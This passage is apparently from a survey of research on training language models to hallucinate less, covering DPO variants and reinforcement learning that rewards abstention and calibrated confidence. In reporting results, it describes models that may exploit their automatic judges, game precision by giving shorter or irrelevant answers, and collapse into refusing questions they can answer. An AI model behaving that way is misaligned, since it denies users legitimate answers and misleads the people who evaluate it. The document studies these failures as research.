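| DPO with Wikipedia labels | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
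| DPO with confidence labels | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

The paper's headline error reductions, 58% for biographies and 40% for medical questions, compare the model trained with DPO on the Wikipedia labels with Llama-2-Chat. In biographies, 25% of Llama-2-Chat's claims were wrong, compared with about 11% after DPO. In medical answers, the shares were 36% and 22%. The training answers contained no biographies of the test people, so the model can't have learned much about them from those answers. It still made more correct claims after DPO than after SFT, which suggests that training helped it choose among facts it had already stored.

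Tian and colleagues also paid people to fact-check answers from the Llama-1 version. The share of correct claims rose from 58% to 85% in biographies and from 66% to 84% in medical answers. This is the most convincing evidence in these trials that a model had become more accurate and hadn't just learned to satisfy the automatic judge.

The method's effect on a finished chatbot is less clear. When applied to Llama-2-Chat, it reduced wrong claims per biography from 6.4 to 4.1 and slightly increased correct ones. But the medical answers hardly changed, with wrong claims falling from 5.5 to 5.3 and correct claims from 9.6 to 9.4. The method also affected style. GPT-4 rated the Llama-1 version's answers as less conversational on 31 of 40 questions, and some biographies listed accurate facts out of chronological order.

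### Why more accurate answers can be worse training data

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama-2 7B became less factual after it was trained to prefer answers written with retrieved documents. The model's biographies had a FActScore of 55.4% with retrieved documents and 39.1% without them. But when DPO trained the model to prefer the biographies written with documents to its unaided ones, its score fell to 23.5%, and its false claims rose from about 24 to 35 per biography. When both answers in each pair came from the unaided model and the one with the higher FActScore was preferred, the score rose from 37.9% to 41.6%.

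Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, found the same problem with Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model a relevant document when it wrote the preferred answers but not when it wrote the rejected ones. The share of correct sentences on their test fell from 49% to 39%, but rose from 49% to 78% when the model wrote both answers without a document.

The labels were probably right in most of these pairs. Lin and colleagues think the problem arises because retrieved documents contain facts the model hasn't stored, so DPO rewards it for asserting things it has no basis for. This matches what Gekhman and colleagues found for supervised fine-tuning. Gu and colleagues suspect that the difference between the two prompts caused the problem. Under either explanation, pairs seem more useful when they compare a model's better and worse attempts under the same conditions.

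### Combining factual and ordinary preferences

A chatbot also has to write stories and follow instructions, so Lin and colleagues changed only the part of its training that concerns facts. In their method, FLAME, the model first classifies whether an instruction needs a factual answer, as a request for a brief history of coffee does, unlike a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. For factual instructions, supervised fine-tuning then uses the base model's own answers, as in Becker and colleagues' trial. In the DPO stage, ordinary preference pairs reward helpfulness, and additional pairs for factual instructions reward a higher share of correct claims. FLAME discards a factual pair if one answer is much more helpful than the other.

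The table shows the average number of claims per biography for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-2.

| Training | Correct claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| Ordinary SFT and DPO | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| FLAME's SFT | 19.9 | 19.5 |
| FLAME's SFT and DPO | 25.9 | 28.5 |

FLAME's biographies had 19% fewer false claims than those from a model with ordinary training, and slightly more correct ones. On two other sets of factual instructions, false claims fell by 26% and 17%, again with no loss of correct claims. On general instructions, a GPT-4 judge preferred FLAME's responses 51% of the time, so it was about as helpful as the ordinarily trained model.

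Biographies from the model trained with FLAME still had more false claims than those from ordinary SFT alone. Ordinary DPO made the answers longer and added eight false claims per biography, and FLAME offset most of that increase. The FLAME model did learn to vary its detail somewhat. It wrote a fairly short biography of Marianne McAndrew, a little-known actress, while the ordinary DPO model wrote a detailed one full of errors. Both models wrote detailed and mostly correct biographies of the better-known actor Ji Sung.

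The judge that labeled FLAME's training pairs and the one that scored its biographies both split answers into claims and check them against retrieved text, so they may make some of the same mistakes.

### Scoring each sentence separately

A preferred answer can still contain errors. Suppose it has seven true sentences and three false ones, while the rejected answer has four true and six false. Ordinary DPO treats each answer as a whole, so it encourages the three false sentences and discourages the four true ones.

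Mask-DPO leaves those seven sentences out of the calculation. It replaces $m$ with

$$m_{\text{mask}} = \sum_{\text{true } s \text{ in } y_w} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)} \; - \sum_{\text{false } s \text{ in } y_l} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)},$$

where the probability of each sentence $s$ depends on the prompt and the text before it. FactAlign, one of the methods that *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) compares, also scores sentences, but it uses a training method called KTO that labels individual outputs as good or bad instead of comparing pairs.

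Gu and colleagues used ANAH-v2, a detector trained to find hallucinated sentences, to decide which sentences were true. They also used it to score the results, and added FActScore as a second measure to check whether the model had learned to exploit ANAH-v2. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B before and after training. The ANAH-v2 row gives the number of sentences across all 177 test questions, and the FActScore rows give the number of claims per answer.

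| Judge and questions | Correct before | Correct after | Wrong before | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANAH-v2, questions like those in training | 461 | 548 | 476 | 161 |
| FActScore, the same questions | 6.0 | 5.9 | 21.3 | 18.6 |
| FActScore, biographies | 16.8 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 15.2 |

On the same questions, errors fell by 66% according to ANAH-v2 but only 13% according to FActScore. Gu and colleagues emphasize that both scores improved, which is some evidence against serious exploitation, but the ANAH-v2 result alone would suggest a far larger benefit. FActScore may understate the improvement because it checks claims against Wikipedia, which omits many true ones. It gave the untrained model a score of only 19% on these questions.

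The two judges give more similar estimates of how much the masking contributes. According to both, ordinary DPO with the same factual labels produced about two thirds of the total gain, so choosing the right answer in each pair seems to matter more than removing the wrong sentences from it.

### Repairing ordinary preference data

Developers already have large collections of ordinary preferences, and Chaduvula and colleagues propose a method, F-DPO, to make them safe to use. They started with Skywork, a set of about 80,000 comparisons, and had GPT-4o-mini label each answer as factual or hallucinated. If the preferred answer was hallucinated and the rejected one was factual, they swapped the two. In the example about Australia, this label flipping would make "Canberra" the preferred answer.

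F-DPO also changes the penalty to

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m - \lambda\,\Delta h)\big),$$

where $\Delta h$ is 1 if the preferred answer is factual and the rejected one is hallucinated, and 0 if both have the same label. The factuality margin $\lambda$, set to 100 in the main experiment, keeps the model learning from a pair for longer. The size of an update is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta m)$ in ordinary DPO and $\sigma(-\beta(m-\lambda))$ in F-DPO. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, for example, ordinary DPO has almost stopped learning from a pair once $m$ reaches 50, because this factor has fallen to 0.7%. In F-DPO it is still 99.3%.

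The final training set had 45,000 pairs. In 20,000 of them, only the preferred answer was factual. Both answers were factual in another 15,000 and hallucinated in the remaining 10,000, so these pairs kept their original preference order.

Chaduvula and colleagues applied F-DPO and ordinary DPO to the same seven models, which have 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. The table shows hallucination rates, in percent, for the held-out prompts and for AlpacaEval, a separate set of 805 instructions. The rates are based on GPT-4o-mini's scores.

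| Model | Held-out prompts: original | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO | AlpacaEval: original | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 11.0 | 15.0 | 9.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8 | 14.2 | 11.6 | 4.4 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2 | 23.8 | 8.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 30.2 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8 | 29.0 | 15.4 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
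| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2 | 8.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

On the held-out prompts, which resemble the training data, F-DPO roughly halved the average hallucination rate, from 22.0% to 11.6%. It did better than ordinary DPO on every model and better than the original model in all cases but Gemma-2-2B. Both changes to DPO helped. For Qwen2.5-14B, the rate was 8.0% with ordinary DPO, 3.6% with label flipping alone, 3.2% with the margin alone, and 0.8% with both.

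The improvement almost vanished on AlpacaEval, where the average rate was 3.5% for the original models and 3.1% after F-DPO. Rates this low leave little room to improve, but Qwen3-8B, which had improved the most on the held-out prompts, got worse. GPT-4o-mini rated 49% of the original Qwen3-8B's held-out answers below 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4% of its AlpacaEval answers. The original model seems to have answered the held-out prompts poorly in general, so the drop from 42.4% to 8.4% on those prompts probably isn't all due to better factual accuracy.

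Another concern is that GPT-4o-mini both labeled the training answers and scored the results. Its scores correlated well with human ratings on a sample of answers ($r = 0.8$), but they didn't always measure factuality. One prompt asked for help writing a guide to breaking an agency's encryption. The ordinary DPO model complied, and GPT-4o-mini gave its answer 1 out of 10 for factuality, on the grounds that it promoted illegal acts. It gave F-DPO's partial refusal a 9. Part of the measured fall in hallucination could therefore come from refusing harmful requests.

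TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions provide a check that doesn't depend on this judge. Qwen2.5-14B answered 50.0% of them correctly originally, 47.2% after ordinary DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO. This is good evidence that the factual labels helped, at least with popular misconceptions.

Some of the false answers that Chaduvula and colleagues used for training were artificial. GPT-4o-mini or a similar model made them by adding two or three plausible errors to correct answers. Such edits may leave traces that are easier to recognize than a model's own mistakes, and Chaduvula and colleagues did not test a version without these artificial answers. Tian and colleagues, Lin and colleagues, and Gu and colleagues instead used answers from models that had not been told to make errors.

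### DPO during pretraining

In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) apply DPO earlier, while continuing to pretrain a base model. They argue that common facts crowd out rare ones. For example, a model may say that the capital of Arno, a former French department in Tuscany, was Rome instead of Florence, because Rome is a much more common answer to questions about capitals. They therefore use the answers that the model gives most often to each type of question as the rejected answers.

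DPO can make "Rome" less likely without making "Florence" more likely, for the same reason it could move probability from Sydney to Melbourne. Liu and colleagues avoid this by adding the usual next-token penalty on the correct answer. The table shows accuracy on PopQA, a set of questions mostly about little-known people, places and works.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
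| None | 13.1% | 16.3% | 23.7% |
| DPO only | 9.7% | 13.1% | 15.7% |
| Next-token penalty only | 30.0% | 38.5% | 13.4% |
| Both (PretrainRL) | 37.7% | 48.6% | 50.2% |

DPO alone reduced the accuracy of all three models on one set of questions but raised it on a second set. The combination worked best on both.

These gains show that the models learned particular facts, but probably don't show that they became less likely to make up others. The PopQA test has 12,518 questions, and the training data consist of about 13,000 questions repeated three times. Liu and colleagues describe no separate test set, so the models seem to have been tested on the same questions they were trained on. The models mostly kept their general ability. Qwen3-4B's score on MMLU went from 52.4% to 52.0%, though its score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks fell from 71.8% to 66.1%. With ordinary fine-tuning instead,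 the scores fell to 31.8% and 4.0%.

### The trade-off between detail and accuracy

A model can raise its share of correct claims by making fewer claims. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) warn in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that a model trained with DPO can learn to do this from the preference pairs, because answers with fewer errors tend to be shorter.

Counting correct and wrong claims separately shows what each method costs. The table gives the change in both for biographies.

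| Method | Compared with | Correct claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues, Wikipedia labels | The same model after SFT | +40% | −61% |
| Tian and colleagues, Wikipedia labels | Llama-2-Chat | −10% | −69% |
| Tian and colleagues, confidence labels | The same model after SFT | −7% | −60% |
| FLAME | Ordinary SFT and DPO | +5% | −19% |
| Mask-DPO | The same model before training | −28% | −52% |
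| Tian and colleagues' method, repeated by Gu and colleagues | The same model before training | −5% | −24% |

The loss of detail isn't inevitable, but it can be large. Mask-DPO removed about 3.5 wrong claims for each correct one it lost. Gu and colleagues' repetition of the earlier method removed about eight, although it removed fewer errors overall. This difference isn't visible in the FActScore percentages, which were 39.4% for Mask-DPO and 38.0% for the earlier method. F-DPO isn't in the table because Chaduvula and colleagues didn't count claims or words. They did prompt GPT-4o-mini to label vague or incomplete answers as hallucinated, which should discourage evasive answers, and helpfulness changed little on AlpacaEval.

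Chen and colleagues tried to remove the shortcut by pairing only answers whose lengths were within about 10% of each other. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with SFT and then DPO to reason before answering. Averaged over six sets of questions, its precision rose from 45.0% to 67.8%, and supported claims per answer rose slightly, from 23.5 to 25.7. But overall quality fell as judged by GPT-4o, which preferred the new answers to the original model's only 37.8% of the time.

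One reason may be that a correct claim can be irrelevant. In an early experiment with online reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It identified him as an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. The answer had high precision and plenty of detail, but most of it didn't answer the question. *Beyond Precision* (2026) proposes a measure that would detect this by collecting relevant facts from documents retrieved for the question and checking how many the answer covers.

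### Subjects other than biographies

Biographies are the most common test because Wikipedia makes them easy to check, but gains on them don't guarantee gains on other topics. For example, training on Tian and colleagues' confidence labels raised Llama-1's share of correct claims from 57% to 78% in biographies but only from 63% to 64% in medical answers.

Training on a wider range of topics may help. With about 2,700 training questions, Mask-DPO scored 69% when each question covered a different topic and 65% when there were three questions on each of 894 topics. The test topics were new to the model in both cases, but ANAH-v2 was the only judge.

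Preference learning can also reduce faithfulness errors in specialized documents. *Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization* (2026) applies DPO to questions about regulations. Training cut a 72-billion-parameter model's rate of errors in details from 14% to 6%. Long inputs remained harder after training. In the paper's analysis by length, the error rate fell from 22% to 8% for short inputs and from 36% to 15% for long ones, which combined 8 to 15 documents.

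## Trials of reinforcement learning that rewards "I don't know"

DPO learns from a fixed set of answer pairs. In other forms of reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training and earns a reward for each one, so developers can reward it for declining questions it can't yet answer. *TruthRL*, the broadest comparison of remedies, found that this reward cut an 8-billion-parameter model's errors by more than half with almost no loss of correct answers. In other trials, similar rewards taught models to decline nearly every question.

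### How GRPO compares answers

Most of these trials use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, the current model writes a group of $G$ answers, and each answer $i$ earns a reward $r_i$. GRPO converts the rewards into advantages,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1, \dots, r_G)},$$

then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. There is usually also a penalty for moving away from the starting model, as in RLHF.

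Suppose a group has two answers to the question about Afonso II's mother. One names Queen Urraca, which is wrong, and the other is "I don't know". If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns −1, both answers get −1. Both rewards equal the group's average, so both advantages are 0 and the model learns nothing from the comparison. If abstaining earns 0 instead, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. The wrong answer has an advantage of −1 and the abstention +1, so the model becomes more likely to abstain on this question.

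GRPO would discourage the same abstention if the other answer were right. With a reward of 1 for naming Dulce of Barcelona and 0 for "I don't know", the advantages would be +1 and −1. GRPO can therefore encourage abstention on some questions and discourage it on others without anyone labeling what the model knows.

But dividing by the standard deviation has a side effect. Suppose a share $w$ of the group's answers are wrong and lose $L$ points each, and the rest are abstentions that earn 0. The average reward is $-wL$ and the standard deviation is $L\sqrt{w(1-w)}$, so the advantages are

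$$A_{\text{abstain}} = \sqrt{\frac{w}{1-w}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{1-w}{w}}.$$

The penalty $L$ has cancelled out. In a group of six wrong answers and two abstentions, each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58 and each abstention +1.73, whether the penalty is 1 point or 9. The size of the penalty still matters in groups that also contain right answers.

In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in models that already abstain most of the time. If seven of eight responses are abstentions, the one attempt has an advantage of $\sqrt{7}$, or about 2.65, if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, again regardless of the penalty. On average, this encourages the model to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. A penalty of 9, meant to make the model answer only when it is 90% sure, would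 not have that effect. Versions of GRPO that subtract the average reward without dividing by the standard deviation avoid this problem.

### Several remedies on the same models

*TruthRL* compared GRPO, using rewards of +1, 0 and −1, with other ways of training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It trained the models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. Questions in the last two sets require combining several facts. The table shows averages over the four sets when the models had no documents to consult. Each abstention rate is 100% minus the percentages of right and wrong answers.

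| Training | Llama: wrong | Llama: right | Llama: abstained | Qwen: wrong | Qwen: right | Qwen: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt allows abstention) | 53.1% | 32.1% | 14.8% | 61.4% | 22.7% | 15.9% |
| SFT on true answers | 75.2% | 24.8% | 0% | 78.7% | 21.3% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 33.5% | 19.9% | 46.6% | 11.3% | 9.8% | 78.9% |
| RLHF | 57.8% | 20.7% | 21.5% | 62.5% | 21.8% | 15.7% |
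| GRPO, right-or-wrong reward | 63.3% | 36.7% | 0% | 70.6% | 28.6% | 0.8% |
| TruthRL | 20.5% | 31.0% | 48.5% | 12.9% | 18.6% | 68.5% |

For Llama, TruthRL had by far the lowest error rate and kept nearly all the correct answers. For Qwen, R-Tuning had a slightly lower error rate than TruthRL but only about half as many correct answers. The right-or-wrong reward produced the most correct answers for both models, but it eliminated abstention and increased errors.

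R-Tuning and TruthRL both encourage abstention, but they differ most in which questions the model declines. Llama was right on about 38% of the questions it attempted before training, 37% after R-Tuning and 60% after TruthRL. R-Tuning made Llama decline more questions without making its remaining answers more reliable. This may be partly because R-Tuning also trains on true answers, and ordinary SFT on such answers made Llama less accurate. R-Tuning did make Qwen more selective, raising its accuracy on attempted questions from 27% to 46%, but TruthRL raised it to 59%.

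The RLHF row is weak evidence about RLHF in general. The paper describes how the researchers built the training data for SFT, R-Tuning and DPO, but not which preferences or reward model they used for RLHF. The averages also don't show that RLHF lowered Llama's error rate from 44.5% to 35.3% on CRAG but raised it on the other three datasets, by 13 points on MuSiQue. The cause could be training too narrowly on CRAG, which different preferences might have avoided.

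When the models could consult retrieved documents, TruthRL cut Llama's errors from 54.1% to 18.8% and also raised its correct answers from 37.7% to 44.4%. Qwen's errors fell from 46.5% to 14.6%, but its correct answers also fell, from 38.6% to 37.6%. DPO with factual labels lowered Llama's errors only to 51.1%. Repeating DPO with new preference pairs collected from the updated model lowered them to 31.7% after three rounds, but they rose to 42.8% after a fourth.

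The caution Llama learned from TruthRL also transferred better to mathematics. After R-Tuning, Llama declined to answer 91% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and got only 2.4% right. After TruthRL, it declined 2.7% and got 84.6% right, slightly more than before training.

These results depend on a language model to grade the answers. Llama's error rate on CRAG after TruthRL varied little with the grader used for the final test, from 18% to 20% across three graders. Changing the grader used during training had a far larger effect. When the researchers replaced it with a simple rule-based check, Llama abstained on about 96% of the questions and got none right. Such a check probably rejects many correct answers because of their wording, so the model would lose a point for those answers and learn to abstain instead.

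The benefit was also smaller for a larger model. TruthRL lowered the average error rate of Llama-3.3-70B from 28.6% to 21.0%, while accuracy stayed at about 51%.

### Collapse into constant abstention

Other researchers have had less success with the same reward. *KARL* trained Llama and Qwen on Natural Questions and found that abstention rose quickly at the start while accuracy fell. With batches of 64, Llama soon abstained on every question. The rewards within each group were then identical, so all the advantages were 0 and the model stopped learning.

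They blame groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Early in training, these were the most common of the groups that influenced how often the model abstained. Every such group pushes the model towards abstaining, and a smaller penalty wouldn't weaken the effect because GRPO cancels out the penalty's size.

Their method, also called KARL, has two stages. In the first, half the questions use a right-or-wrong reward, which scores wrong answers and abstentions equally, so a group with no right answer has no effect on training. For the other half, the reward depends on the group. If at least one answer in the group is right, abstaining loses a point, as a wrong answer does. If none is right, abstaining earns a point. The second stage uses this group-dependent reward for every question. The table shows results on Natural Questions.

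| Training | Llama: right | Llama: wrong | Llama: abstained | Qwen: right | Qwen: wrong | Qwen: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Rewards of +1, 0 and −1 | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% |

After training with KARL, both models gave more correct answers and far fewer wrong ones. On biomedical questions, which were not in the training data, Llama's errors fell from 43.9% to 9.5% and its accuracy rose slightly to 57.7%. With the fixed rewards, its accuracy fell to 39.0%.

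Whether KARL is better than the fixed rewards depends on how much wrong answers matter. For Qwen, KARL raised correct answers on Natural Questions by 14 points but wrong answers by 19, so the fixed rewards do better if right and wrong answers are weighted equally. For Llama, KARL does better under that weighting.

Both stages seem necessary. Llama got 36.0% right when trained only with the group-dependent reward. When the first stage used only the right-or-wrong reward, Llama stopped abstaining altogether, and the second stage couldn't restore abstention because the model never produced an "I don't know" to reward.

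Che and colleagues offer a more general explanation of collapse. Let $p$ be the model's probability of answering a question, and write it as $p = \sigma(v)$, where $\sigma$ converts any number $v$ into a probability. In their simplest case, without GRPO's division, training changes $v$ in proportion to

$$p(1-p)\,\big[g - \beta(v - v_0)\big],$$

where $g$ is the average reward for answering, $v_0$ is the starting value of $v$, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The first term in the brackets pushes the model toward answering or abstaining, and the second pulls it back toward where it started. The factor $p(1-p)$ multiplies both. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. The penalty that should prevent a drastic change therefore becomes weakest when the model has almost stopped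 answering.

If each question had its own $v$, the model would learn to decline only the questions it usually gets wrong. But a language model uses the same parameters for all questions, so training on hard ones can also make it less likely to answer easy ones.

Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of questions on which always answering would lose points. The model had to choose between answering and refusing with its first token. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering 500 easy questions that weren't in the training data fell from 100% to less than 1%. It still got 94% to 97% of them right when forced to answer, so it hadn't forgotten the answers. In a control run where the hard questions didn't contribute to the reward signal, the median stayed at 100%. This is strong evidence that the hard questions made the model refuse the easy ones.

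A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as quickly but began answering again after more than 6,000 steps. The researchers ran that test only once, and they didn't test refusals in the model's own words.

According to their theory, a model can collapse only if answering every question would lose it points on average. They suggest that TruthRL avoided collapse because its training data may not have met this condition, especially with retrieved documents. The figures for Llama partly support this. With documents, the untrained model got more CRAG questions right than wrong, but without them it got 40.1% right and 44.5% wrong. Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee collapse, so TruthRL's success without documents doesn't contradict the theory.

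### Adjusting the reward for abstention

Developers can also change the reward for abstaining. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −1 and an abstention scores $a$, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above $(1+a)/2$. This threshold is 50% when $a$ is 0, 65% when it is 0.3, and 37.5% when it is −0.25.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested several reward values for "I don't know" on two small models, using multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. The first row shows the untrained models with "I don't know" as an extra option.

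| Reward for abstaining | Granite 2B: right | Granite: wrong | Granite: abstained | Qwen3 4B: right | Qwen3: wrong | Qwen3: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 44.8% | 48.6% | 6.6% | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% |
| −0.5 | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7.0% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 15.0% | 6.0% | 78.0% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

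The pattern fits Che and colleagues' condition. Without the option to abstain, Granite got 46.8% of the questions right, below the 50% threshold for an abstention reward of 0, and it largely stopped answering at that reward. Qwen3 got 67.5% right, just above the 65% threshold for a reward of 0.3, and it kept answering. The same reward can therefore leave one model answering questions while a less accurate model abstains on most of them.

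Jha and colleagues conclude that moderate rewards for saying "I don't know" reduce errors without severely damaging accuracy. But Qwen3 gained little from training. At a reward of 0.3, its correct answers fell by about as much as its errors, so its score was no better than the untrained model's when one point was subtracted for each error. The test set also had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

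The same method did not teach Granite to abstain on open-ended math problems. The untrained model almost never declined one, so training had hardly any abstentions to reward. Jha and colleagues then added a step before reinforcement learning, fine-tuning Granite on data in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". After both steps, the model abstained on 39% of the math problems and got 35% right and 26% wrong, compared with 46% and 54% for the untrained model. Choosing the "I don't know" labels at random worked better than basing them on the questions Granite had failed. The researchers suspect that the labels based on failed questions made the model abstain too often before reinforcement learning began.

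In the TruthRL experiments, the best reward for abstention depended on how much one values an abstention compared with other answers. The table shows Llama's results on CRAG with retrieved documents, with accuracy calculated from the other two rates.

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

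*TruthRL* favors a training reward of 0 for abstaining, which gives the highest score when the scoring gives no points for an abstention and deducts 1 for an error. If an abstention earns half a point, a reward of 0.5 gives the highest score. But raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 seems worthwhile in most situations, since it avoided about seven errors for each correct answer lost.

Some newer methods vary the reward by question. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts with TruthRL's rewards and adds $1 - 2\hat p$ to the advantage of each abstention, where $\hat p$ is the share of attempts in the group that are right. This adds 0.67 if one of six attempts is right and subtracts 1 if all are right. *TIAR* makes this adjustment after GRPO calculates the advantages, because raising the reward for abstaining would lower the advantage of the rare correct answers to hard questions.

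The improvement was small. Pan and colleagues measured how well the model chose when to abstain, and their method beat TruthRL on 17 of 31 test sets, with one training run per method. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that use a search engine. It gives a higher reward for abstaining on questions the model is less likely to answer correctly and adds a penalty meant to prevent collapse.

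### Rewards for accurate confidence

A different approach has the model answer every question and state how confident it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use the reward

$$R = z - (c - z)^2,$$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the model's stated confidence between 0 and 1. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of the accuracy of probability forecasts.

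Suppose an answer has a 40% chance of being right. The average reward is 0.16 if the model states 40% confidence, 0 if it states 0%, and −0.2 if it states 100%. The average reward is highest when the stated confidence matches the chance of being right. If that chance is $q$, the highest average reward is $q^2$, so answers that are more likely to be right can get a higher reward. Without the first $z$, a model could get a perfect score by deliberately giving wrong answers with 0% confidence.

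Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions that come with supporting paragraphs. They removed some of the paragraphs so that the model often lacked the information it needed. They measured calibration error, the average gap between the model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that were right, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Six other test sets: accuracy | Six other test sets: calibration error |
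|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for accurate confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Calibration on HotpotQA became almost perfect, with practically no loss of accuracy. On other tests, the right-or-wrong reward made calibration worse than before training, while the new reward roughly halved the calibration error. The remaining error of 0.21 is large, and on unfamiliar tests the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be true.

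The stated confidence also became more useful for deciding which answers to withhold. After training with the right-or-wrong reward, confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. After training with the new reward, a right HotpotQA answer had higher confidence than a wrong one in about 69% of comparisons. Prompting the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward to think about its uncertainty lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

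This training doesn't reduce the number of false answers unless an application hides low-confidence answers. But it lets developers choose the threshold after training, so the same model can guess in a trivia game and withhold an uncertain answer about an elevator's weight limit. Che and colleagues recommend this approach because a model that never learns to refuse during training can't collapse into refusing everything. They gave correctness twice the weight that Damani and colleagues did, and the approach worked on mixtures of questions that had made abstention training collapse. But they read the confidence from the model's internal state and did not test confidence stated in words.

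### What reasoning training does to hallucination

Developers commonly train models to reason by rewarding right answers to math and programming problems. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that this makes models less likely to say when a problem has no answer. They trained four models on competition math, with an instruction in every prompt to say "I don't know" when appropriate. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterward.

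In one example, the task is to find the number erased from a set of consecutive numbers, given the average of the rest. The original problem stated that the numbers started at 1, but Shi and colleagues removed that detail. A model with ordinary reasoning training assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded the model for declining to answer them. The table compares this with ordinary reasoning training.

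| Model | Declined unanswerable math: ordinary | With 10% unanswerable | Declined unanswerable factual questions: ordinary | With 10% unanswerable | GSM8K accuracy: ordinary | With 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% | 90% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% | 90% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% | 83% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% | 80% | 80% |

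The three larger models improved sharply, but the smallest needed a mixture with 30% unanswerable problems to improve as much. Accuracy on solvable problems usually fell by 5 points or less, although on one contest it fell by 7 to 10 points for the three Qwen models.

The transfer to factual questions doesn't establish that the models had learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge, which is how Shi and colleagues interpret it. The test contains only unanswerable questions, such as where all aliens are located, so a model that declined every factual question would score 100%. The training also gave no reward for declining a solvable problem that was too hard for the model. It therefore taught models to detect defective questions, which is different from recognizing when they can't answer a valid question, such as one about someone's birthday.

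Released reasoning models also do worse on long factual answers. Chen and colleagues compared two of them with similar models that answer directly. On average, 44.7% of DeepSeek-R1's claims had support, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, and 38.3% of QwQ-32B's did, compared with 51.4% for Qwen2.5-32B. QwQ-32B's answers contained more supported claims than Qwen2.5-32B's, so part of its extra error came from saying more, but DeepSeek-R1's contained fewer than DeepSeek-V3's. Chen and colleagues suspect that the training focused on math and code and neglected factual accuracy. The models in each pair differ in more than one kind of training, so these comparisons are weaker evidence than an experiment that trains the same model with different rewards.

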